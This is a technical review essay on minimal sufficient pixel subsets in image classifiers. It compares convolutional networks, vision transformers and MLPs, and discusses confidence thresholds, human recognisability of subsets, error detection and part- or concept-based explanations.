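The subsets from different architectures overlapped little. When the most accurate networks from each family were compared in pairs, the average Dice coefficient ranged from 0.14 (EVA Giant and Inception V4) to 0.30 (ConvNeXt and ViT Large).

Differences in set size limit some of these coefficients. Even if every pixel in EVA Giant's 5.4% also belonged to Inception V4's 23%, the coefficient would be only about 0.38. Random subsets of those sizes would give about 0.09, so the observed 0.14 is a weak overlap even allowing for size. The EVA Giant and ConvNeXt sets are closer in size, and their coefficient of 0.29 is about five times what random subsets would give, although most of their pixels are still in different places.

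The average Hausdorff distance was smallest between ResNet152 and ViT Large, at 79, and largest between ConvNeXt and Inception, at 139. These large values are less informative because a single remote pixel can determine the distance.

Two networks can also use the same evidence even when their subsets overlap little. In one photograph of a seashell, ResNet152's subset shared no pixels with the other networks' subsets, which clustered near the top of the shell. But Kelly and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked subset for each network, and a photograph often has several. If the top and bottom of the shell are each enough for both networks, a small difference in ranking could give two subsets with no overlap. Comparing all the subsets from each network would be a better test.

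Neither study measures how many connected pieces the subsets form. Each patch in the 7×7 grid is a block of 1,024 connected pixels, and ReX also tends to select clumps, so the example pictures cannot show whether transformers rely on less coherent evidence than convolutional networks.

### Do transformers need more of the image?

The table compares the results after converting Jiang and colleagues' patches to shares of the image. Because the methods differ, only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

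| Study | Hidden area | Rule | ResNet | ConvNeXt | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Blurred | 90% of confidence | 14.9% | 12.5% | Swin-T 16.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Zeros | 90% of confidence | 15.6% | 14.2% | Swin-T 14.3% |
| Chockler and colleagues | Zeros | Top class | 3.3% | 2.9% | ViT-B/32 16.9% |
| Kelly and colleagues | Zeros | Top class | 13.4–14.4% | 5.0–8.1% | ViT 9.9–15.6%, EVA 5.4–7.0% |

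Changing only the baseline, from blur to zeros, reverses the order of ResNet50 and Swin-T, which then need 7.65 and 6.99 patches respectively. The number of sub-explanations falls from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T and from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T. Jiang and colleagues suggest that zeros weaken the evidence for every class, including competing classes, so Swin-T needs fewer patches to reach high confidence. But zeros enlarged the sets for ConvNeXt-T and LeViT-256 by about 0.8 patches each, so this explanation cannot apply equally to all networks. The researchers tested only one network of each type with zeros.

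The choice of baseline probably affects architectures differently. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) explains that a convolutional network must process whatever fills a hidden region, and black pixels can push its prediction towards another class. A vision transformer takes a set of patches and can run with some of them removed. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies but transformers classify correctly when they omit the hidden patches. The ImageNet comparisons filled the hidden areas for transformers too, so the transformers did not use this advantage.

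#### Fixed patches and free pixels

The grid could also favour transformers. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that transformers tolerate missing areas better when those areas line up with their patches. A transformer with 16×16-pixel patches divides the image into a 14×14 grid, so each square of Jiang and colleagues' 7×7 grid contains exactly four patches. This alignment should make the transformers' sets smaller, but the ordinary transformers had larger sets than ResNet50, so alignment cannot explain that result.

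Partly masked patches could help explain ViT-B/32's large subsets in the comparison by Chockler and colleagues, who describe the network as an outlier. It uses 32×32 patches, and ReX can cut through them anywhere, leaving some that are part photograph and part zeros. These may be hard for the network to interpret. Kelly and Chockler also used ReX with zeros and found that Swin-T, which starts with much smaller patches, and ResNet50 both needed very few pixels to keep the class. MobileNet, a compact convolutional network, needed more than either.

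#### Training and scale

Pretraining is a strong candidate explanation for the small subsets of EVA and ConvNeXt-V2. Both families are trained to predict the content of hidden parts of images before they are trained to classify, so they have already processed many incomplete images like the ones ReX gives them. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) found that such pretraining makes both a vision transformer and ResNet-50 more robust to missing patches. Training on images with patches removed had a similar effect.

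The same change in training can also affect one architecture more than another. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) inserted patches from other images into training photographs, which generally improved ConvNeXt's accuracy on partly hidden objects but hardly helped transformers. The small ConvNeXt-T had 82.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs with or without this training, so two networks with the same design and the same ordinary accuracy can still differ in accuracy on partly hidden objects.

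Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small subsets may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that a network has learned accidental details of its training images. But EVA and ConvNeXt-V2 are among their most accurate networks on images outside the training set. It seems more likely that those families have small subsets because they were pretrained on images with hidden regions. Such pretraining cannot be the only cause of small subsets, because the ConvNeXt-Large that Chockler and colleagues tested did not have it and needed just 2.9% of the image.

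Kelly and colleagues also conclude that larger networks tend to have smaller subsets. This holds within EVA and ConvNeXt-V2, but both of their Huge ViTs need more pixels than ViT Large. The subset sizes of the two Huge networks also differ by more than five percentage points. Scale may matter, but comparing these networks cannot separate its effect from that of differences in training.

Subset size poorly predicts robustness to random patch removal. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that DeiT-S kept 70% accuracy with half of the image regions removed, while ResNet50 fell to 0.1%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) found that ResNet-50 lost nearly all its accuracy when ConvNeXt-T, with the same amount of the image removed, still classified more than half the images correctly. Yet ReX can find 3.3% of an image that is enough for ResNet50 to classify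 it. A network can do very well on one test and very badly on the other because a search selects the most favourable pixels, whereas random removal leaves typical ones.

The figure is 3.3% for ResNet50 and about 14% for the ResNet152s, although they belong to the same family and both studies used ReX with zeros and the top-class rule. The networks differ in depth and training, and the studies ran them with different software. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, which is much larger than the one between ResNet50 and Swin-T that first suggested a disagreement. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that transformers need more or less of an image than convolutional networks.

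### The dispute over confidence thresholds

Kelly and colleagues object to Jiang and colleagues' definition of sufficiency because it doesn't require the original class to be the top prediction. If a network gives "fox" a probability of 0.30 for the full photograph, a set of patches that gives "fox" 0.27 meets the 90% threshold, even if it gives "hyena" 0.40. Kelly and colleagues add that with a low enough threshold, any set of patches would count as sufficient. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) makes the same criticism of structured attention graphs.

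The objection is correct, but it matters less at a 90% threshold than at a low one. If the network gives the full image's top class a probability above 0.56, every set that passes the 90% threshold keeps that class above 0.5, so it remains the top class. The problem can arise only for photographs that the network classifies with less confidence, and a researcher could easily exclude these or also check the top class.

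The top-class rule has the opposite weakness because it can accept subsets with very low confidence, such as the "washbasin" subset that passed at a probability of 0.04. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this about their subsets and leave open whether some results are too uncertain to be meaningful. A confidence threshold excludes such subsets. Even *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, which criticises the definition in structured attention graphs, adds a threshold to its own method to improve the explanations.

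The top-class rule has a clear advantage for comparing architectures because it does not depend on the scale of the logits, whereas fixed and relative thresholds both do. Suppose a two-class network's logit for the correct class leads by 2 on the full image and by 1.1 on a subset. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.75, so the subset has 85% of the original confidence and fails the 90% test. Doubling all the logits changes the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.90, so the same subset has 92% and passes. Part of a difference in subset size between networks under the 90% rule could therefore come from how confident the networks are in general.

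Kelly and Chockler applied both rules in their search for δ-confident explanations. They also computed sets that are both sufficient and necessary, so that removing them from the photograph changes its predicted class. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), which also uses ReX, describes such sets as generally larger than those that are only sufficient. When Kelly and Chockler further required the set to match the original confidence almost exactly, ReX needed about 53% of the image on average, compared with 4% to keep the top class.

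Because the difference is so large, it makes sense to report subset size at several confidence levels, always with the top class preserved. If one architecture needs fewer pixels at every level, the choice of rule doesn't affect the ranking. If the ranking changes between levels, a single average hides that one network predicts the class from very few pixels but needs many more to reach high confidence.

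### Patch-based MLPs

Neither study includes *MLP-Mixer* (2021), which uses neither convolution nor attention. It divides an image into patches and alternates between two small fully connected networks, one that combines the features within each patch and one that combines information across patches. There seems to be no published measurement of its minimal sufficient subsets.

MLP-Mixer would be a useful addition because it uses fully connected layers and reaches competitive accuracy on ImageNet. The network that combines patches has a separate weight for each position, so the shuffling argument for ordinary MLPs also applies to whole patches, and the design does not favour neighbouring patches over distant ones. Running the same search on MLP-Mixer, a ResNet and a vision transformer with matched training would show whether convolution leads to more compact subsets on photographs, as it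 appears to on handwritten digits.

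## Whether small or connected subsets make a model easier to understand

A person can take in a short stroke faster than a scatter of dots. This suggests an argument that convolutional networks are easier to understand than fully connected ones:

1. Convolutional networks have smaller sufficient subsets.
2. Their subsets are more connected.
3. People understand small, connected subsets better.
4. A subset that people understand shows how the network decides.
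5. Convolutional networks are therefore more interpretable.

The claim about size holds for verified subsets on handwritten digits but reverses on traffic signs and CIFAR-10. The claim about connectedness is based on example pictures of digits, and no published study seems to have measured it on other images. Even if both claims were true for all images, the conclusion would still depend on the two claims about people. The best evidence on the claims about people comes from networks that classify photographs using pixels in which people can see almost nothing.

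### Confident decisions from two dozen pixels

In the follow-up to their digit study, Carter and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: ResNet20 (0.27 million weights), ResNet18 (11.2 million) and VGG16 (14.7 million). They ran the same backward search as on digits, but raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.99. The average subset was still only 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels.

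Overinterpretation occurs when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. An adversarially trained network also had this problem.

Overconfidence in the networks could make the subsets look too small. Carter and colleagues checked this by rescaling each network's logits so that its confidence matched its accuracy. The average subset grew to 2.9% for ResNet20 and 3.5% for ResNet18, which is still tiny. For VGG16 it grew to 8.3%, but only 23 test images still reached the threshold, down from 9,048.

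In each test image, they also kept the 51 pixels (5%) that the search ranked highest and set the rest to the dataset average.

| Network | Accuracy on full images | On the chosen 5% | On a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks classified the chosen pixels almost as accurately as the full images, and slightly more confidently. On random pixels they did no better than guessing.

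Four volunteers then tried to classify 100 masked images, all of which the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. The volunteers were right 19% of the time when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40% when they saw 30%, and 68% when they saw 50%. People are right about 94% of the time on full CIFAR-10 images.

If understanding a subset means recognising what it shows, this result contradicts the claim that smaller subsets are easier to understand. A smaller subset takes less time to look at but gives the viewer less to recognise. The sample was only four people, but the gap between 19% and more than 90% is far too large to be due to chance.

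The comparison favours the networks, since the search chose the pixels to suit them. People might do much better with 51 pixels that traced the outline of a horse. The test also provides little evidence about connectedness, because the volunteers never saw connected and scattered subsets of the same size.

### Searching ImageNet photographs

The exact search is too slow for ImageNet, so Carter and colleagues developed a faster method, Batched Gradient SIS, which estimates the effect of masking each pixel:

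$$g_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial M_i} f\big(x \odot (1 - M)\big)$$

Here *f* is the network's confidence in its predicted class, the mask *M* is 0 for a visible pixel and 1 for a hidden one, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A high value of $g_i$ means masking pixel *i* should raise the confidence, or at least not lower it much. One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every pixel.

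The method masks the 100 pixels with the highest values, recalculates the gradient, and repeats until the whole image is hidden. It then restores the batches in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. Inception v3, the main ImageNet network in the study, takes images of 299×299 pixels, so masking a whole image takes 895 gradient calculations. Carter and colleagues could process 32 photographs in one to two minutes.

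The resulting pixel set is always sufficient, because the method checks it by running the network. It may not be minimal, because a batch can include unnecessary pixels and a gradient reliably predicts the effects of only small changes.

With a threshold of 0.9, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the photograph. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". Many of the pixels were outside the object. The subset for a pizza was mostly the edge of the plate and the table, the subset for a giant panda included bamboo, and the subset for a traffic light consisted of sky. A vision transformer gave similarly unreadable results, although the paper shows only one example.

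Across 1,000 photographs, the sufficient pixels were concentrated along the borders. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. They may be right, but the search method probably contributes to the pattern. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method also tended to select pixels near the edges, whereas the exact search with random tie-breaking tended to select pixels near the centre for ResNet20. Border pixels are evidently enough for these networks, but the networks may still use the object when it is visible.

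### Training new networks on the subsets

A few odd pixels might be enough for one network's prediction by accident, even if they carry no information about the images. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the chosen 5% of pixels in each training image. A new ResNet18 reached 95.0% accuracy on the matching test subsets, almost the same as with full images. They conclude that the pixels contain real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset.

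This experiment has a serious weakness because the positions and colours of the remaining pixels can reveal the class the network predicted. The network had access to the whole image when it chose those pixels, and its choice depended on its prediction. Carter and colleagues used the predicted class instead of the true label to avoid leaking the truth, but the prediction is right more than nine times in ten, so revealing it usually reveals the true label too.

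Their own results for different pairs of networks support this explanation. The last three columns give the accuracy of a new network trained and tested on pixels that another network chose.

| New network | Full images | Pixels from ResNet20 | Pixels from ResNet18 | Pixels from VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
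| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.6% |

ResNet20 is more accurate with the 5% of pixels selected by ResNet18 than with the whole image. Accuracy is nearly constant within each column, so it depends almost entirely on which network selected the pixels rather than which one learned from them. This would be expected if the new networks were partly inferring the selecting network's prediction from the pixels it chose.

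Random pixels cannot carry such a message, so they give cleaner evidence. Networks trained on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image were right 50% to 54% of the time, about five times as often as guessing would be. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5% accuracy after training on a random 10% of the pixels, compared with 71.4% on the chosen 10% and 77.2% on full photographs. These results show that photographs contain a lot of redundant evidence. But a random tenth of a large photograph is a grainy version of the whole scene, which people might well recognise, so the ImageNet result doesn't show that meaningless patterns are enough to classify an image.

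### Why a faithful subset can mean nothing to people

The CIFAR-10 subsets are faithful in that the network makes the same decision when given only those pixels. The difference between networks and people has several likely causes.

One reason is that the network only has to choose among ten classes. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum, in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, point out that in a similar ten-class dataset, a single blue pixel suggests a fish, a bird or an aeroplane. A network can add up dozens of these weak hints, using the exact colour value of each pixel. People depend much more on outlines and parts, which disappear when 95% of the image is hidden.

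Another cause is the search itself. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and the search selects for those that keep the network's confidence high. It may find combinations that would never determine how the network classifies an ordinary photograph. The poor transfer between two separately trained ResNet18s fits this explanation, because each network seems to respond to its own combinations.

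A network might use the pixels in a sufficient subset when it classifies the full image, or it might respond to them only when everything else is blank. Sufficiency tests can't distinguish between these cases. Carter and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the subsets matter on full images. On CIFAR-10, misclassified images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones at every threshold they tried. The networks were less confident about the misclassified images, which would normally mean that more pixels were needed to reach a threshold. Carter and colleagues suggest that reliance on small, meaningless patterns causes some of the errors.

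### Making the subsets larger

If small subsets are a symptom of overinterpretation, a better network should have larger ones. Carter and colleagues tried two ways of achieving this.

The first was an ensemble, which averages the logits of several separately trained networks. Five ResNet18s together reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for one, and the ensemble's subsets were larger than those of its individual members. Averaging explains most of the increase. Suppose there are two classes, and a few pixels give one class a lead of 10 logits in one network but have no effect on the other four. The average lead is only 2 logits, which gives a probability of 0.88, so the subset has to grow until it produces a lead in more of the networks.

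They also tried input dropout, which hides each pixel with 20% probability during both training and testing. This enlarged the subsets too. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 1 to 3 percentage points, but accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose by 5 to 6 points.

Carter and colleagues count larger subsets as an improvement because their volunteers recognised larger subsets more often. The gains in accuracy are solid. However, the researchers did not show the new subsets to anyone, and only inferred from their size that they are more meaningful. An ensemble's subset could be five meaningless patterns side by side, which would be larger but no easier to understand.

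### Minimal patches for people and for a network

Square patches are useful for testing connectedness because every pixel in a patch touches its neighbours. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum built a convolutional network that classifies an image from its single most informative patch. The network cuts the image into overlapping squares, enlarges each to 32×32 pixels and scores them separately. It then picks the class with the highest score in any square. They trained 16 versions, with patches from 32×32 pixels down to 2×2.

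The experiment used a variant of CIFAR-10 with fewer similar classes, so that a wheel, for example, could belong to a car but not a truck. With colour patches of 10×10 pixels, about a tenth of the image, the network was right at least half the time for every class. It needed larger patches for greyscale images.

In an earlier experiment, Shimon Ullman and colleagues looked for the smallest image patches that people can recognise. A patch qualified if people could recognise it but not a version that was 20% smaller or had 20% lower resolution. With these reductions, the share of people who recognised the patch fell abruptly, by 71 percentage points on average.

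Fonaryov and Lindenbaum found a similar drop in their network. At the sharpest step, shrinking the patch to the next size lowered confidence in the correct class by about 0.6 on average, and by more than 0.5 for roughly 70% of the images.

One number is a share of people, and the other is the confidence of a single network. Going from 10×10 to 8×8 pixels also removes 36% of a patch, while going from 30×30 to 28×28 removes only 13%. The similarity doesn't mean that the network and people recognise the same features.

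The example patches suggest that small or connected subsets often don't make a model easier to understand. In some examples, a person can identify the object in the network's minimal patch but not in the next smaller one. In others, a person can't identify it even in the minimal patch, or can still identify it in the smaller one. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum judged this themselves rather than running an experiment with participants, but a single counterexample is enough to show that a solid, connected piece of an image can be unrecognisable.

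Connectedness probably helps people somewhat, because connected pixels can preserve an edge or an outline. Nobody appears to have tested this on sufficient subsets. An experiment could show people two equally large subsets of the same image, one connected and one scattered, and compare how often they recognise the object in each.

### What a recognisable subset leaves out

Even a perfectly recognisable subset may not show how the network decides. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a photograph that ImageNet labels "home theater". An EVA network agrees with the label, while a large ConvNeXt classifies the photograph as "television", yet the two networks' subsets are very similar in size and position. Someone who saw only those pixels could not tell which network gave which answer, because a subset shows where there is enough evidence but not how the network weighs it.

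In another photograph, the best networks from all five families mistake a grey fox for a hyena. Their subsets cover the middle and rear of the body but leave out the tail, whose black stripe and tip would help a person identify the fox. This does not prove that the networks ignored the tail, because a minimal subset leaves out any pixels the network doesn't need to reach the same classification.

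Showing a readable subset can also leave people unaware of an unreadable one. For example, a network might be able to recognise a giant panda from its face alone or from the bamboo alone. If a researcher shows only the face, the network appears to work as people would hope, and nobody learns that it might label an empty bamboo grove "giant panda". Methods with a smoothness penalty make this more likely because they tend to produce explanations that look sensible. Carter and colleagues warn that such methods can mislead users about whether a model behaves as intended.

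Recognisable strokes raise the same problem on digits. No one has tested whether the convolutional network would mistake letters containing those strokes for a 4.

The natural way to test interpretability is to show people subsets from each network and ask them to predict that network's decisions on new images. None of the studies that compare architectures has done this. Wu and colleagues leave the question of whether the subsets are useful to people for future work. Kelly and colleagues mostly avoid the word "explanation" because they doubt that such small sets would explain much to a person.

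### Subset size as a warning sign

A subset can be useful even if people can't interpret it, because its size may indicate that the network's prediction is wrong. But wrong predictions have larger subsets in some studies and smaller ones in others.

| Study | Images | Type of subset | Wrong answers compared with correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | MNIST | Verified | Larger, 399 pixels against 177 |
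| Kelly and colleagues | ImageNet | Masked, top class | Larger by 2.6 percentage points |
| Carter and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Masked, confidence threshold | Smaller |

The result for verified subsets arises because wrong answers tend to have narrow leads, and when the lead is narrow, fewer pixels can vary without changing the predicted class. The two masked results are hard to reconcile because the studies used different images, searches and definitions of sufficiency. Anyone who wants to use subset size as a warning of wrong answers first has to measure how the two are related in the network they are using.

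#### Wrong answers on digits and traffic signs

Wu and colleagues collected 500 correct and 500 incorrect classifications for MNIST digits, and the same for traffic signs. For each dataset, they trained a simple classifier on 700 of these to recognise errors from the subset's size and the network's confidence. On the remaining 300, it was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with 50% for guessing. Size alone was about as informative as confidence alone.

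These figures come from samples in which half the answers are wrong, and real networks are wrong much less often. If a network made 600 errors on 10,000 images, and the detector were right 82% of the time for both correct and incorrect answers, the detector would catch 492 of the errors but also flag 1,692 correct answers. Fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be correct. The detector could still help decide which cases a person should check.

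Subsets were also larger for digits deliberately altered to mislead the network. The fully connected network's subsets averaged 466 pixels on altered digits that it still classified correctly, compared with 177 on normal ones. Large subsets might therefore reveal some attacks that fail to change the network's classification.

#### Unfamiliar images

Subset size worked better for detecting images of a kind the network had never seen. Wu and colleagues tested their MNIST convolutional network on 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 images and 300 traffic signs, after cropping the colour images and converting them to greyscale. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random digit. Subset size achieved an AUROC of 93% for CIFAR-10 and 98% for traffic signs, both higher than the network's confidence achieved.

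The result is strong, but the task is easy because digits are mostly black and photographs are not. Counting the black pixels might separate them about as well. Handwritten letters would be a much harder and more realistic test. Computing the subset also takes about 45 seconds per digit, while the confidence is available immediately.

#### Checking the 2.6% on ImageNet

Kelly and colleagues report that wrong classifications increase subset size by 2.6%, after adjusting for differences between the networks. They measure size as a share of the image, so this should mean 2.6 percentage points rather than a relative increase.

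The averages for individual networks confirm that the adjusted difference of 2.6 is in percentage points, not a relative increase. EVA Giant's subsets cover an average of 5.2% of the image when it classifies correctly and 6.5% when it classifies incorrectly, whereas a relative increase of 2.6% would give only 5.3%. Across all 15 networks, the average gap is 2.5 percentage points, close to the adjusted figure.

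Kelly and colleagues call the effect small, but its relative size depends on the network. The 1.3-point gap for EVA Giant is an increase of 25%, while the 1.9-point gap for Inception-ResNet V2 is an increase of only 8%. Kelly and colleagues propose comparing the size of each new subset with the sizes for earlier correct and incorrect answers. They don't report how many errors this would catch, and a difference between averages is of little use if the sizes for correct and incorrect answers overlap heavily.

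### Parts and concepts instead of pixels

Some researchers accept that pixels mean little to people and look for sufficient sets of other features. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses prototypes, which are pieces of training images that the network has stored as typical of a class. The network measures how strongly each prototype appears in a new image and adds up the results, weighting them differently for each class.

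Such networks usually explain a decision by listing the strongest prototypes, but the list may not be sufficient. Soria and colleagues show this with an imaginary network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
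| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first image scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. Its strongest prototype is the royal beak, so the usual explanation would be that the bird has a royal beak. The second image has the same strongest prototype at the same strength, but it scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal.

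One of their methods adds prototypes in order of strength until the class is certain. Here it can stop after the second strongest, the emperor's neck patch. That prototype has a strength of 3, so each of the three left out can have a strength of at most 3. Even in the worst case, royal then scores 95 and emperor 81. The explanation now needs two prototypes, and one of them is evidence for the other species.

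The result is much easier to discuss than a set of pixels, but the names in the example are only there to help the reader. Training neither used nor produced them. A real network provides pieces of images without names, and people have to guess whether colour, shape or something else made the pieces similar.

The method also requires a prototype network, so it can't compare an ordinary convolutional network with an MLP. *Beyond $L_2$* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends it to prototype networks with other similarity measures, which allows comparisons within that family.

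Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, drop the need for prototypes by treating each unit in the layer before the output as a concept. If those units range from 0 to 1 and the output layer is a weighted sum, checking whether a set *S* of them is sufficient takes little work. For each rival class *k*, the smallest possible lead of the predicted class is:

$$\text{lead}_k = b_k + \sum_{j \notin S} \min(0, w_{jk}) + \sum_{i \in S} w_{ik} u_i$$

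Here $u_i$ is the output of unit *i*, $w_{ik}$ is its weight for the predicted class minus its weight for class *k*, and $b_k$ is the difference between the two classes' constants. Units outside *S* take their least favourable values. *S* is sufficient if the lead is positive for every rival class *k*.

Even on a task with only three classes (cats, dogs and birds), these sets contained 354 of the 512 units on average with the best search method. The units may not correspond to anything a person could name, so Hoarau and colleagues convert each set into a heat map over the image, using a standard attribution method. The guarantee covers only the values of the units, so the highlighted pixels might not be sufficient by themselves. Hoarau and colleagues did not test whether the heat maps help people.

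*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) comes closest to explaining a model in ordinary words. People first label the parts of objects, such as a bird's head, wing and beak, in a small number of images. A program transfers these labels to similar images by matching their features. A beam search like the one for structured attention graphs then finds minimal sufficient sets of superpixels, and the program replaces each superpixel with the name of its part. Finally, it looks for a short list of part combinations that covers as many images of the class as possible.

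The translation introduces errors. The label transfer was correct for 84% of segments on average, so if errors were independent, all three names in a three-segment explanation would be correct only about 60% of the time. Rathore and Tadepalli also acknowledge that several classes can share the same combination of parts. "Head, wing and beak" describes most birds, so it doesn't explain why the network chose one species over another.

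They also tried rules about how parts are arranged, such as a head above a body. They left the background out of these rules because they considered it uninformative, although this reduced the number of images the rules could explain. If a network recognises pandas partly by their bamboo, a user would need to know that, and rules without the background would omit it.
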